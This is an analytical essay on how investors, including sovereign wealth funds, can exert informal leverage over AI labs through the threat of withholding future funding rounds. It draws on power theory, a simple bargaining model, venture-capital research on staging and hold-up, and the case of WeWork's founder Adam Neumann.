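Informal leverage can work through a stated threat, through a hint, or without the investor saying anything. "We won't invest if you publish" is a threat. A fund manager who asks, during a meeting about the next round, whether the surveillance report is really coming out this spring is probably hinting. If no one from the fund mentions the report and the lab shelves it anyway to keep the fund happy, that is anticipated compliance, meaning that the lab adjusts to what it expects a powerful party to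 want before being asked.

A threat is the easiest of these to prove and often the riskiest to make. The lab can leak it, and the investor must then either carry it out or look weak. Baldwin cites Bachrach and Baratz's remark that someone who has to apply a sanction has already failed, and points out that this holds for punishments but not for rewards. An investor that walks away has lost the investment and failed to persuade the lab. A hint is less risky because the investor can always claim that it was only asking a question, but the lab may miss the hint or mistake simple curiosity for one.

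Baldwin also argued that whether the same words are a promise or a threat depends on what the other side already expects, so "today's reward may lay the groundwork for tomorrow's threat." An employee who expected a $200 bonus sees a $100 bonus as a punishment. "No bonus tomorrow unless you work hard today" is alarming the day before a company traditionally pays Christmas bonuses, but means little the day after.

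An offer from a fund that has never invested in a lab is a possible gain for the lab. After the fund has bought into several rounds, as the Qatar Investment Authority has at Anthropic, the lab may start to count on it. The fund can then make the lab fear a loss just by sounding less keen than last time. This works only if the lab already expects further investment. Amodei's phrase "implicit promise" of future investment, which Kurko quoted from the memo, describes that expectation accurately.

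Emerson's theory fits threats better than cases where no one makes a demand, because he wrote that power becomes visible only when A demands something that B would rather refuse. The political scientist Carl Friedrich addressed those other cases in *Man and His Government* (1963). He tied influence to the "rule of anticipated reactions", which says that people shape what they do around how they expect someone else to react. For example, if a minister never proposes a bill because he thinks parliament would reject it, parliament has influenced him without making a demand.

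Clark and colleagues got the same result from an extended version of their game, in which the government first decides whether to take anything from a citizen. A government that depends on a citizen who could profitably leave takes nothing from her, so she never has to protest. They concluded that the most powerful people in a society are the least likely to be seen using their power. Their example is the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family whose motto translates as "To be, not to be seen" and who were reported in the late 1990s to control 40% of the country's stock market.

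This makes leverage hard to study. If a fund never complains about a lab, the lab may already be doing everything the fund wants, the fund may have given up because it has no influence, or the fund may be content. Clark and colleagues give the example of East Germany, whose citizens seemed loyal until Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989. Once they could leave, they protested in the streets in large numbers, and the government turned out to depend on them. Open quarrels between investors and companies are also a skewed sample. In the extended game, where each side knows what the other wants and will do, no one protests, so real quarrels suggest that one side misjudged the other or that the investor was weaker than it thought.

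Showing that a lab complied in anticipation of an investor's wishes requires evidence beyond the lab's silence, because if silence were enough, nothing could count against the claim. An internal message advising staff to wait until the funding round closes before speaking publicly would be strong evidence. So would a pattern in which the lab criticizes surveillance by states that own none of its shares but not similar surveillance by states that own some.

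Asking the people involved may not reveal whether a fund influenced a lab's decision. Emerson used the term "cost reduction" for a process in which the weaker side changes its values so that giving in hurts less. A researcher who has shelved a report may come to believe that it was never very good, and then sincerely deny that the fund had anything to do with it. The balance of opinion inside the company can also shift. According to Jaquette's notes, Pfeffer and Salancik argue that the groups that bring in scarce resources gain the most say over decisions. At the University of Arizona, for instance, science and engineering faculty had more influence than others because federal research grants were the largest source of revenue. At a lab that depends on investment, the staff who deal with investors might gain influence in the same way, and they are also the most likely to notice that a report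 could offend an investor.

### A simple bargaining model

The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how the parts of the argument fit together. It doesn't estimate any real lab's position.

A lab plans to raise an amount K. One investor would supply k of it and wants the lab to do something the lab would rather not do. If the investor leaves, the lab can find replacement capital r from others. Let V be the value of the lab's plans to the people who run it at a given level of funding, after allowing for the shares they must sell. Let q be the chance that refusing the demand loses the investor's money. The lab gains by accepting only if

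cost of the demand < q × [V(K) − V(K − k + r)].

The bracketed term is the damage to the lab if the investor leaves. Multiplying it by q gives the expected damage from refusing the investor, which is the most the lab would give up to avoid that damage. Both of Emerson's variables are inside the bracket. How much the lab wants the money determines how quickly V falls when money is missing, and r measures what the lab can get elsewhere. Pfeffer and Salancik's point about discretion is reflected in q, since an investor that can't withhold its money has a q of zero.

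Suppose the lab plans to raise $30 billion, including $3 billion from the investor. If the lab refuses the investor's demand, there is an even chance that the investor will leave, and every dollar the lab then falls short costs it $2 of value. If others would replace $2.7 billion, the investor's departure would leave the lab $0.3 billion short and cost it $0.6 billion of value. The expected loss from refusing is half of that, $0.3 billion, so the lab should reject any demand that would cost it more. If no one would replace the money, the departure would leave the lab $3 billion short and cost it $6 billion of value, so the limit rises to $3 billion. The investor's leverage is ten times greater in the second case, even though its wealth and determination are the same.

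Now suppose that when this investor leaves, others get scared and withdraw another $5 billion. The limit rises by $5 billion in each case.

| Situation | Money missing if the investor leaves | Value lost | Most the lab would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.7 billion replaced | $0.3 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Nothing replaced | $3 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| $2.7 billion replaced, others withdraw $5 billion | $5.3 billion | $10.6 billion | $5.3 billion |
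| Nothing replaced, others withdraw $5 billion | $8 billion | $16 billion | $8 billion |

The withdrawals increase leverage most for an investor that looked easy to replace, by a factor of almost eighteen. This investor's power comes from what other investors would infer from its departure, and its own $3 billion hardly matters. A lead investor, whose decision others watch closely, could therefore have far more leverage than a follower with the same amount of money.

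Even a small q can give an investor leverage if the money is hard to replace. A 5% chance of losing $3 billion that no one would replace sets the same $0.3 billion limit as a 50% chance of losing an investor whom others would mostly replace. So it may make sense for a lab to respond to a threat it thinks is probably empty.

The size of the demand matters as much as the size of the limit. Even the lowest limit in the table, $0.3 billion, is far more than most labs would lose by delaying one report. But a lab might judge that a training cluster in a country whose government it distrusts would cost it much more than any figure in the table. An investor with modest leverage is therefore likely to succeed with many small demands but fail with a large one. The model also includes only the lab's own losses. If the main victims of a shelved report are people under surveillance, shelving it may harm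 them seriously even if the lab loses little.

Several of the assumptions are too simple. The loss of $2 per missing dollar probably isn't constant, because a lab would cut its least useful projects first, unless it needs the full amount for one large contract. An investor might also leave after getting what it wanted. If the probability of its leaving is 70% after a refusal and 20% after compliance, refusing adds only 50 percentage points, so q should be 50%.

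More seriously, the table covers only one demand. Nienhüser explains that, in resource dependence theory, complying with a demand makes further ones more likely, because outsiders take past success as a sign that they will succeed again. A sensible lab would add the expected burden of those later demands to that of the current one and give way less often than the table suggests, though a lab that considers only the current funding round would leave them out.

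### When an investor would really walk away

An investor that refuses to invest gives up its own profit. Suppose the fund in the example expects its $3 billion of shares to earn $1.5 billion more than its next-best investment. Once the lab has refused the demand, declining to invest would cost the fund that $1.5 billion and wouldn't get the report withdrawn. A fund that cared only about profit from this one deal would invest anyway, and the lab could predict this and ignore the threat.

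A fund's threat to leave a round is more believable if the fund has a good alternative, such as a rival lab raising money on similar terms. When many investors compete for a round, they tend to push the price up until the shares are only slightly better than other investments, so each investor would lose little by leaving. But the lab can also replace investors most easily in those rounds. In a round that is hard to fill, a departure would hurt the lab more, but an investor that has obtained a low price would give up more profit by leaving. A threat is therefore often less believable when carrying it out would do the lab more harm, which limits how much leverage a purely financial investor is likely to have.

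Some investors want more than a financial return. The government behind a sovereign wealth fund may care more about a data center at home or its reputation abroad than about one investment. Giving up $1.5 billion would cost a fund the size of Qatar's about 0.25% of its assets, and an official who ordered the fund to stay out of a funding round would lose none of his own money. A fund that deals with many companies may also accept a loss with one so that the others take its wishes seriously.

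In other cases the investor needs no resolve. A fund may think that a lab's quarrel with its government will lose the lab customers in the region, making the shares worth less to the fund. If the lab refuses to end the quarrel, the fund leaves for that reason. The lab can't dismiss the threat as a bluff, though the episode starts to look like ordinary commercial pressure.

Owning shares in the lab can make an investor more reluctant to leave, because leaving could reduce the value of those shares. If its departure would lower the lab's value by $6 billion, an investor with 1% of the lab would lose $60 million on its existing stake, which may not deter it, while one with 15% would lose $900 million. A large shareholder might still get what it wants by investing a little less than the lab had hoped, since this would show its displeasure and lose it less money than leaving.

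### Four test cases

An outsider with no shares in a lab can have informal leverage if the lab wants it to invest in the next funding round. The Qatar Investment Authority was in this position in the summer of 2025, between Amodei's memo and the fund's first purchase of Anthropic shares. When the fund bought shares, Anthropic named it as a "significant" investor, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). No known evidence shows that the fund asked for anything in the weeks before the purchase. But if it had any leverage over Anthropic, it had some during those weeks, when a list of shareholders would not have included it.

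A large shareholder with no more money to invest has little informal leverage. FTX's bankruptcy estate was in this position at Anthropic in early 2024. Anthropic already had FTX's money and no one expected the estate to invest again, so the estate had nothing to withhold. It might have threatened to sell its shares to a buyer Anthropic didn't want, but the founders could reject buyers. A rich shareholder that has finished investing could still put informal pressure on a lab by criticizing it to other investors, but that pressure would depend on their money and would work only if they listened.

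An investor that has committed to fund the next round has no informal leverage from that round, provided the lab can enforce the commitment. In the model, q is then zero, however badly the lab needs the money. If the commitment depends on targets, the investor's influence comes from an explicit condition. The investor may also have informal leverage from the round after that, which it hasn't promised to fund. A commitment that takes years to enforce in court may not help a lab that has to pay for computing next month, so an investor that could delay payment would keep some discretion.

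The hardest case is an investor whose wishes match the lab's. Suppose a fund and a lab both want a data center in the fund's home country, and the lab builds one. Even if the lab depends heavily on the fund, the fund's money has not changed its conduct, because the lab would have built the data center anyway. Clark and colleagues mention a similar debate among political scientists over whether owners of capital get favorable policies because they are powerful or because they are lucky. On this definition the fund is lucky, at least for now. If the lab later came to think the data center was dangerous but kept expanding it for fear of losing the fund's next investment, the fund would be using informal leverage, even though the lab's actions and the fund's wishes were the same as before.

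## Why the power to refuse the next round matters in venture finance

Venture capital firms relied on the power to refuse a funding round long before AI labs existed. They back young companies, many of which fail, and they rarely provide all the money a company will need up front. They fund the next stretch of work and then decide whether to continue. Economists call this staged financing, and their research on it is the closest thing to a test of what investors gain from being free to refuse the next round.

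### The option to stop paying

Suppose a startup needs $50 million now and another $50 million in a year to finish a product. The product has an even chance of working. If it works, the company will be worth $200 million. Otherwise the company will be worth nothing. If investors pay the full $100 million at the start, they get back $100 million on average, so they only break even.

Now suppose the first year's work will show whether the product can succeed. Investors who pay in two stages can keep the second $50 million if it can't. That saves them $25 million on average, so a project that only broke even is now worth $25 million.

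Fluck, Garrison and Myers (2005), in *Venture Capital Contracting and Syndication*, treat a startup as a chain of such options, in which each payment buys the right to decide whether to make the next one. They explain that the founder shouldn't make that decision because she is risking someone else's money, and so is usually happy to continue as long as there is any chance of success.

If staging is a way of keeping watch on a company, investors should check more often where more can go wrong unseen. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, tested this on a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Three features of a company's industry predicted more frequent monitoring:

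- **Few tangible assets.** An investor can recover some money by selling a failed company's buildings and machines, but not its plans.
- **A high market value compared with book value.** Most of such a company's worth lies in future growth, which a founder can easily oversell.
- **Heavy spending on research.** Research often produces things that are of little use to any other company.

Gompers's results suggest that AI labs would raise money often, because they do a lot of research and most of their value lies in expected growth. Anthropic's recent rounds did come only months apart. But the investors in Gompers's study gave companies only a little money at a time to limit their losses, while Anthropic's frequent rounds probably had more to do with how fast its spending plans and share price were rising.

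Smith (1999), in *Team Production in Venture Capital Investing*, used the history of GO Corporation, a startup backed by the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, to argue that the threat of dilution may matter even more to founders than the threat that an investor will abandon them. A founder who starts with the whole company and sells 20% of it in each of three rounds keeps 51%. If slow progress lowers the price and she has to sell 40% each time, she keeps only 22%. Smith points out that the venture firm can protect itself from dilution because it has the right to buy into every later round.

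Dilution is a weaker threat to a lab whose valuation keeps rising, as Anthropic's has. A lab that had to raise the same amount after a bad year would give up a much larger stake.

Investors and founders can also write the conditions for later payments into the first contract. *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts* (Bienz and Hirsch, 2005) studied 464 funding rounds at 290 German companies. In some, the investor had promised further money if the company reached set milestones. In others, the two sides left the next round entirely open, and others combined the two methods. The choice depended on how much bargaining power each side expected to have when the company next needed money. An open round leaves more room for informal leverage than explicit milestones do, because the investor hasn't said what would satisfy it.

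### How an early investor can hold up a company

Hold-up means extracting better terms from a partner who has already committed and would lose a lot by going elsewhere. A founder who has spent two years on a company is in that position, and her first investor can exploit it under an ordinary contract.

While a company spends its first money, its investor sees the accounts, meets the engineers and hears from customers. The investor learns things the founder could not prove to a stranger, such as whether the team works well together. When the money runs low and the founder looks for more, new investors know less than the old one, but they can see whether it is investing again. If it isn't, they will wonder whether it has found a problem. The founder can offer an innocent explanation, but a founder with something to hide would do the same, so new investors offer a low price or stay away.

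An existing investor can predict that outside investors will be suspicious if it refuses to fund the next round. It can therefore offer less than the company is worth, as long as it offers slightly more than the founder could get from them.

How much a refusal hurts a company depends on how well outsiders think the investor can judge it. Suppose outsiders believe there is an even chance that the company is good, and that the investor judges correctly 90% of the time. If the investor declines to invest again, outsiders should lower their estimate to 10%. If they think the investor judges correctly only 60% of the time, they should lower it only to 40%. A founder may therefore have more to fear from a respected investor's refusal than from a mediocre one's.

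Fluck and colleagues wrote that when existing investors decide not to take part in a new round, they are in practice usually deciding to shut the company down. It is also hard for a founder to bypass an existing investor by finding new backers herself, because they may back out if that investor refuses to join them.

Other investors learn something from a refusal only if they expected the investor to take part. AVC's *On Getting An Outside Lead*, a post on a venture investor's blog, warns that a founder is in a difficult position when an investor known for leading later rounds makes no offer. A fund that never invests twice in the same company sends no signal by staying out. By this reasoning, a sovereign wealth fund that has joined several consecutive rounds at a lab could do more damage by skipping the next one than a fund that had bought shares only once.

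### What hold-up costs, and why an investor might give it up

A founder who expects her investor to press her for better terms later has less reason to work hard now. Fluck and colleagues built a computer model to see how much value this destroys. In their main example, a project needs an investment of 50 now and 50 later. Its expected value is 150 if the founder works as hard as possible, but effort costs her something, and she chooses how hard to work. The table shows the value left after deducting the investment and the cost of her effort.

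| Who provides the money | Founder's gain | First investor's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founder, from her own pocket | 37.90 | none | 37.90 |
| One investor, in two stages | 3.43 | 13.58 | 17.01 |
| One investor, all at the start | 7.53 | 19.36 | 26.89 |
| One investor at first, then competing newcomers | 7.05 | 20.50 | 27.55 |
| Competing investors in both stages | 36.02 | 0 | 36.02 |

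When one investor controls both stages, the project loses more than half its value. The founder's effort in the first stage falls by about half because she knows the investor will set the terms of the second. The investor also makes less than it would by paying everything at the start, even though paying upfront would leave it no way to stop a failing project.

The investor does even better by letting newcomers set the price of the second round. It ends up with a smaller share of a more valuable company, and its gain rises from 13.58 to 20.50. A promise to be fair wouldn't have the same effect, because the investor would profit from breaking it once the founder had done the work. But in the model, competition stops newcomers from charging more than a fair price.

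Venture firms aren't usually contractually obliged to bring in other investors, but Fluck and colleagues describe doing so as standard practice, and they had some evidence that the resulting terms are fairly competitive. In their model, a founder facing a single investor owns a smaller share of the company the better it does. Earlier research on real venture contracts had found that founders' shares instead grew as their companies succeeded.

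Paying in stages can be worthwhile even with hold-up. When Fluck and colleagues moved most of the spending to the second stage (10 now and 90 later) and doubled the uncertainty about the outcome, the total was 38.87 with a single investor paying in stages and 27.53 with payment at the start. The option to stop was then worth more than the founder's lost effort. An AI lab resembles this version more closely, since each generation of models has cost far more than the last and nobody knows what the next will earn.

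Fluck and colleagues acknowledge that all these numbers depend on invented inputs, though they checked their main results over a wide range of them. A more serious weakness is that the newcomers in the table know as much about the company as the first investor does, which Fluck and colleagues doubted was realistic. If newcomers know less, they will again check whether the first investor is taking part, and that investor will regain some of its power. Bringing in other investors therefore protects a company best when they can judge it for themselves.

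### Choosing investors whose refusal would hurt less

A founder who understands hold-up can prepare for it when she picks her first investors. *Informational Holdup by Venture Capital Syndicates* (Hong and Mella-Barral, 2024) examines which syndicate, or group of investors who fund a round together, she should choose. Highly skilled investors can value a project more accurately, which lets them offer more at the start. But if a syndicate of only the best investors later declines to continue, no one else will invest in the company. The founder does better with a syndicate of middling overall skill, and best with one whose members differ widely in skill.

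When a syndicate's members differ in skill, its refusal to reinvest is ambiguous. In the model, a syndicate reinvests only if every member likes what it sees, so one mistaken member is enough to stop it. In a worked example, only 20% of projects are good. If two expert newcomers examine a company and both like it, they should put the chance that it is good at about 63%, with no other information. If they know that two highly skilled existing investors have declined to continue, their estimate should fall to about 30%. If those two were an expert and a near-novice, it should fall only to about 44%, because the novice may have been wrong.

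By the same reasoning, an AI lab would be safer with a mixture of backers who might leave for different reasons than with a few whose judgment the whole market follows. In the model, though, the existing syndicate makes one offer and can't improve it if the founder rejects it. A real investor that likes the company would often rather improve its offer than lose the deal, which gives the founder more room to bargain.

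Hong and Mella-Barral studied US venture rounds from 2010 to 2014, including 4,447 syndicated rounds at companies that later raised money again. In 19% of these rounds, none of the investors took part in any later round. So companies can sometimes replace every member of a syndicate, which would be almost impossible if an existing investor's refusal to fund the next round were always fatal.

This figure doesn't show how often companies survive a refusal, because it leaves out those that never raised money again. If 100 companies lost all their investors and 80 of them closed, only the other 20 could appear in it. It also includes companies that left their old investors because the business was doing well. In the paper, companies with better prospects were more likely to change their whole syndicate, but this pattern was statistically significant only after the third round.

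The paper's evidence that mixed syndicates are replaced more often, as the theory predicts, depends on statistical adjustments for other differences between companies and investors. In the unadjusted figures, 22% of syndicates disappeared from later rounds when all their members were in the third quarter of investors by experience, counting from the least experienced. Only 18% did when the members ranged from the second quarter to the top one, which gives a similar average.

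The study also tested whether founders who would struggle to convince outsiders choose more mixed syndicates. It measured how well connected founders were through their previous jobs and companies, assuming that strangers are more likely to believe a well-connected founder. In first and second rounds, less connected founders did have more mixed syndicates. From the third round on, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

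Hong and Mella-Barral take this as a sign that hold-up matters mostly in early rounds, and they offer two explanations. The first is that a first-round investor has several later rounds in which to press the founder for better terms, while an investor in the second-to-last round has only one. The second is that outsiders know least about a company when it is young.

Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. The study didn't measure hold-up itself, and the link between mixed syndicates and later replacement continued in third and later rounds. Even rounds from the fourth onward averaged only $22 million, about one three-thousandth of Anthropic's Series H. If hold-up fades as outsiders learn more about a company, it should be weak at a lab that thousands of analysts, customers and journalists follow.

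### Whether a powerful investor is safer inside or outside

An investor can also have power because it controls a large part of the available money, even if it knows no more than anyone else. In *May the Force be With You*, Hellmann and Thiele (2018) asked whether such an investor wants the company's price to be high or low.

In one example, a company is raising $10 million, and one investor already owns 20% of it. The new shares would make up 50% of the company at a post-money valuation of $20 million, or 40% at $25 million.

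Suppose the investor puts in $3 million, or 30% of the round. At the lower valuation, it gets 30% of the new shares, which is 15% of the company. Its old shares shrink from 20% to 10%, so it owns 25% in total. At the higher valuation, the new shares give it 12% and its old shares shrink to 12%, for a total of 24%, so it prefers the lower valuation. If it puts in only $1 million, it prefers the higher one.

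| Investor puts in | Stake at $20 million valuation | Stake at $25 million valuation | Preferred price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 15% | 16% | High |
| $2 million | 20% | 20% | Indifferent |
| $3 million | 25% | 24% | Low |

The turning point is the investor's pro rata share, which is $2 million here. A short formula shows why:

final stake = old stake + fraction of company sold × (investor's portion of the round − old stake).

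Selling a larger fraction of the company at a lower price increases the investor's final stake if it buys more than its pro rata share, and reduces that stake if it buys less.

A new investor has no existing stake to protect, so it always wants a low price. In the full model, the supply of other money is limited, so a powerful investor can force the company to offer everyone better terms by investing less. If it already owns shares, it has a reason not to do this, because a lower price would hurt its existing stake. If its power is moderate compared with its stake, it even invests extra to push the price above the competitive level.

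Hellmann and Thiele conclude that a company is best off without a powerful investor, but that if one exists and the company will need its money later, the company should bring that investor in early. The investor will demand a low share price in the first round because it knows how much trouble it could cause as an outsider, but the company more than makes up for this with a better price in the second round.

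This advice differs from the advice to avoid the most skilled early investors because the two models deal with different sources of power. Hellmann and Thiele assume that everyone has the same information, so outsiders learn nothing from an existing shareholder's refusal. Hong and Mella-Barral's advice suits an obscure company that needs a few million dollars. Hellmann and Thiele's suits a well-known company that needs enormous sums, which is closer to the position of a leading AI lab in 2026.

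Even so, the argument applies only to investors that mainly want to make money on their shares. It is not a good reason for a lab to bring in a Gulf fund early, because owning shares may not change the fund's other goals.

### Rounds funded only by existing investors

If investors often exploit their position, the signs should appear in inside rounds, in which only existing investors take part. With no new investor to check the price, they could buy shares cheaply at the founder's expense. But they might also be rescuing a company that no one else will fund.

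Venture investors have sometimes used inside rounds, in which only existing investors buy shares, to dilute founders. In *Kalashian v. Advent*, investors who controlled the board bought shares in an inside round at half a cent each, cutting the founders' stake from 8% to 0.007%. The company later went public, and its share price reached $70. The founders sued, and the investors settled for $15 million after a week-long trial. *Do VCs Use Inside Rounds to Dilute Founders?* (Broughman and Fried, 2012) recounts the case and adds that lawyers then advised venture firms to let outsiders set the price whenever possible.

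To find out whether such behavior was common, Broughman and Fried collected records on 45 Silicon Valley companies acquired in 2003 or 2004. These companies had held 90 rounds after their first, and 26 were inside rounds. They compared the valuation in each company's last round with the price the buyer paid. If investors had been taking cheap shares, the valuations in inside rounds should have been low compared with the sale price.

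After adjusting for stock market changes and other factors, Broughman and Fried found that valuations in inside rounds were more than twice as high, relative to the sale price, as in rounds with a new investor. The difference was smaller but still present among the 16 companies that had made money for their investors, where founders had the most to lose.

Most of the inside rounds look like rescues. Only four of the 21 companies that had one made a profit for their investors, compared with 12 of the other 24. Almost all the founders said their investors had encouraged them to look for outside money first. Three founders considered an inside round unfair, but in all three cases the investors lost money and had a contractual right to be repaid before the founders got anything, so a fairer price would not have changed what the founders received.

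A larger study, *Inside Rounds and VC Returns* (Rhodes-Kropf, Ewens and Strebulaev, 2015), fits this picture. It found that inside rounds led to more failures, fewer stock market listings and lower returns than rounds with a new investor. If the existing investors had been buying shares too cheaply, they should have earned higher returns. The relationship remained strong after the researchers explored whether investors were throwing good money after bad, whether returns had been measured wrongly and whether the companies had received too little capital.

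These findings are evidence against the idea that venture investors routinely exploit founders through inside rounds, but weaker evidence against hold-up in general. Broughman and Fried's sample was small, came from the years around the dot-com crash and included no company that went public. An investor can also use its power without an inside round. If a founder makes a concession because she fears that her investor will stay out, the investor then joins an ordinary round alongside newcomers, and the concession doesn't appear in the data.

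Broughman and Fried suggest that fear of lawsuits kept the investors from rigging the share price. This makes sense for venture firms that control a board and set the price of their own shares, since a founder can sue over an unfair price. The same fear would do little to restrain a fund that has no control over a lab and declines to invest, because a founder would find it much harder to sue over a refusal.

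### From share prices to a lab's policies

Most of this research is about what happens to a company's price, its founder's effort or its chances of survival. Little of it covers whether an investor changed what the company made, published or refused to sell.

*Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) is a partial exception, connecting the fear of losing future funding with the kind of work that gets done. It examines healthy companies that fail because investors have stopped investing. In October 2008, for example, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia warned a colleague that any company without at least a year's cash was in trouble.

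The fear that later funding won't come can be enough to stop a project from starting. The startup that needs $50 million twice was worth $25 million on the assumption that someone would pay for the second year if the first went well. If investors think there is a 40% chance that nobody will, the project loses $5 million on average and they won't start it. Raising all $100 million at once would remove this risk but also the option to stop, and the project would again only break even.

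Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf show that this problem is worst for the most innovative companies, because the option to stop funding is worth most when the outcome is hardest to predict. When investors expect money to be scarce, they switch to safer companies, so doubts about the next round can affect what an industry works on. But no investor in the model asks a company to change its plans. The effect comes from investors choosing different companies, which is closer to general commercial pressure than to informal leverage.

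Studies of venture firms probably overstate what a passive shareholder could achieve just by refusing to invest. Broughman and Fried note that venture firms typically negotiate the right to block any later funding round they oppose. A firm with this right can stop a company from raising money from others, while a fund without it can only withhold its own. When venture firms extract concessions from founders, some of their power may therefore come from this contractual right.

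The best companies can also choose among investors. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) compares venture capitalists who narrowly made the Midas List, an annual *Forbes* ranking of the top 100, with others who narrowly missed it. Those on the list went on to back more successful companies, mainly through new investments. Jackson and Strebulaev favor the explanation that fame helped listed investors get into startups that many investors wanted to join. Few startups have been as sought after as the leading AI labs, so an investor that refuses to join a round may give up a place it can't easily get back.

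All this suggests that a prospective investor would struggle to force a bad price on a leading lab. A low price costs the founders and every other shareholder money, and they can all see it. Smaller favors may be easier to get, partly because fewer people would notice them. Most shareholders would never find out about a delayed report, for example.

Other investors might also react differently to a refusal made for non-financial reasons. In the hold-up models, a refusal frightens them because it suggests that the company is worth less than they thought. If they believe that a fund left because a lab criticized the fund's government, they learn nothing about the lab's revenue or its AI models. They may doubt that explanation, since any company that loses a backer would prefer to attribute the loss to principle. But it would be easier to believe about a state-owned fund with known political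 interests than about a venture firm that cares only about returns. A Gulf fund's departure might therefore scare off fewer investors than the departure of a leading venture firm with the same amount of money.

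## Founders who held voting control and still gave way

Legal scholars have studied founders who resigned under investor pressure despite having enough votes to stay, a more drastic result than a low share price. Such a founder can legally ignore her investors, and her job is about the most they could ask her to give up. If she resigns anyway, she must be responding to something other than their votes. Anthropic's founders have similar protection through their special share.

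### Why founders with the votes resign

*Ousted* (Aran and Pollman, 2023) describes founders who ran their companies, secured strong or controlling voting power, and then resigned under pressure. Aran and Pollman say this happens regularly, but that its exact frequency is hard to quantify.

A founder who holds voting control may still give way under four kinds of pressure. The company may be short of money or performing badly. Regulators or shareholders may take legal action. Employees and the public may turn against the founder. The founder may also have personal reasons to leave, such as illness or a wish to do something else. Several of these usually occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

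According to Aran and Pollman, startup boards rarely hold contested votes, and venture capitalists often get more influence from their ability to withhold later funding than from their voting rights. An investor can also decline to vouch for a company when other investors ask about it. The investor may give up less this way, because it can still join the next round and keep its profit after giving a lukewarm reference. Aran and Pollman base their claim on examples and earlier work about staged financing, and nobody has measured how much influence comes from each source.

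The examples also differ in how much future funding mattered. Matthew Salzberg was a controlling shareholder of Blue Apron, a meal-kit company, when he stepped down as chief executive in November 2017. Its shares had fallen about 70% since it went public that June. He resigned as chairman in September 2021, while Blue Apron was preparing to raise $78 million by selling new shares. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that his second departure was connected to the fundraising.

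John Foley of the exercise-bike company Peloton had nearly 40% of the votes, and two co-founders had another 18%. He stepped down as chief executive in February 2022 after a hedge fund campaigned for his removal. Goldman Sachs had also been asking him for more collateral on personal loans, which he had secured with Peloton shares that were losing most of their value. Foley denied that the loans were the main reason he left. If they did matter, the pressure came from a bank that had already lent to him, rather than from prospective investors in Peloton.

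### WeWork in September 2019

The need for future money is much easier to see at WeWork, which provided shared offices on flexible terms. Adam Neumann co-founded the company in 2010 and ran it. Its largest investor was SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate led by Masayoshi Son, which had invested in January 2019 in a deal that valued WeWork at $47 billion.

WeWork published its plans for a stock market listing in August 2019. The shares held by its founder, Adam Neumann, carried 20 votes each. According to the prospectus, quoted in Fortune's *A Mess Any Way You Look at It* (2019), he would control the outcome of shareholder votes, including the election of directors. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, the banks managing the sale, had objected to these arrangements before publication. WeWork's leaders dismissed the banks' objections, according to Fortune's *The Remarkable Rise—and Epic Fall—of WeWork’s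 Charismatic, Controversial Founder Adam Neumann*.

Prospective buyers of the shares objected too, and WeWork could not ignore them. Fortune's *WeWork Cuts Power of Founder Adam Neumann to Get Its IPO Back* (2019) reported that by mid-September the company expected a valuation as low as $15 billion. On September 13 WeWork said it would cut Neumann's votes from 20 per share to 10 and let the board remove him as chief executive, according to Axios' *WeWork reins in CEO to save IPO* (2019). The investors whose reaction forced these changes had influence because WeWork wanted to sell them shares, though many of them presumably owned none at the time.

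The changes weren't enough, and WeWork postponed the sale a few days later. The delay also put a $6 billion loan at risk, because banks had agreed to lend the money only if WeWork completed a successful share offering by the end of the year. WeWork needed both the sale and the loan because its expenses in the first half of 2019 were $2.9 billion, almost $1.4 billion more than its revenue of $1.54 billion.

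Son was soon among those pushing Neumann to resign. *WeWork Board Members Want to Kick Founder Adam Neumann Out of the Corner Office* (Tan, McBride and Davis, 2019) reported that Neumann could still dismiss the entire board on his own. He resigned as chief executive on September 24, the day after the article appeared, and stayed on as non-executive chairman. Aran and Pollman quote one account that he voted against himself.

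WeWork was still running out of cash, and SoftBank agreed to a rescue on October 22. WeWork announced that SoftBank would bring forward a $1.5 billion payment due in April 2020, provide about $5 billion in new debt, and offer up to $3 billion for other shareholders' stock. Neumann gave the board the right to vote his shares. SoftBank and its Vision Fund gained the right to name five of the ten directors, according to *In re WeWork Litigation* (Bouchard, 2020), a Delaware court opinion that takes most of its facts from Neumann's complaint.

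### Who could block what at WeWork

Each party could stop something the others wanted, but only Neumann's power came from votes.

| Party | What it could block | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Neumann | Any shareholder decision, including a change of directors | Make anyone buy shares or lend money |
| Other directors | Little, since Neumann could dismiss them | Remove him against his will |
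| Likely buyers of the new shares | The stock market listing | Vote on anything |
| Banks | The $6 billion loan, if the listing failed | Make the listing succeed |
| SoftBank | Any rescue beyond the $1.5 billion it already owed | Outvote Neumann |

Neumann made two concessions, with different funding at stake in each. He gave up his job four weeks before the rescue agreement, while directors were still trying to save the listing. The funding at stake then was mainly the share sale and the loan that depended on it. He gave up control of his votes in October, when the listing could no longer realistically raise cash and SoftBank was offering some. Son may have hinted at a rescue while pressing him to resign, in which case SoftBank's money was also at stake in the first concession.

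The loan agreement explicitly required WeWork to complete a share sale, but it did not require Neumann to leave. The condition still gave the share buyers more power, because by refusing to buy they could also deprive WeWork of $6 billion from its lenders.

WeWork is therefore good evidence that people without votes can make a founder who holds nearly all the votes give way. It is weaker evidence for the power of any one investor, because the likely buyers shared a complaint about Neumann and WeWork could not escape it by finding others. They also doubted that the business would ever make money, so some of the pressure was simply commercial. Neumann's resignation did not bring them back, and a month later the company needed a bailout.

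Neumann's own finances also mattered. Banks had given him a $500 million credit line secured largely by WeWork stock, and they wanted to revise its terms as the stock's value became doubtful. BNN Bloomberg's *SoftBank unveils US$9.5B WeWork rescue, gets 80% stake* reported that he would leave with as much as $1.2 billion in stock, a new $500 million credit line from SoftBank and a consulting fee of roughly $185 million. SoftBank was paying for his cooperation as well as pressing for it. Because SoftBank had a large stake to protect, a threat to let WeWork fail was less believable, which probably raised Neumann's price.

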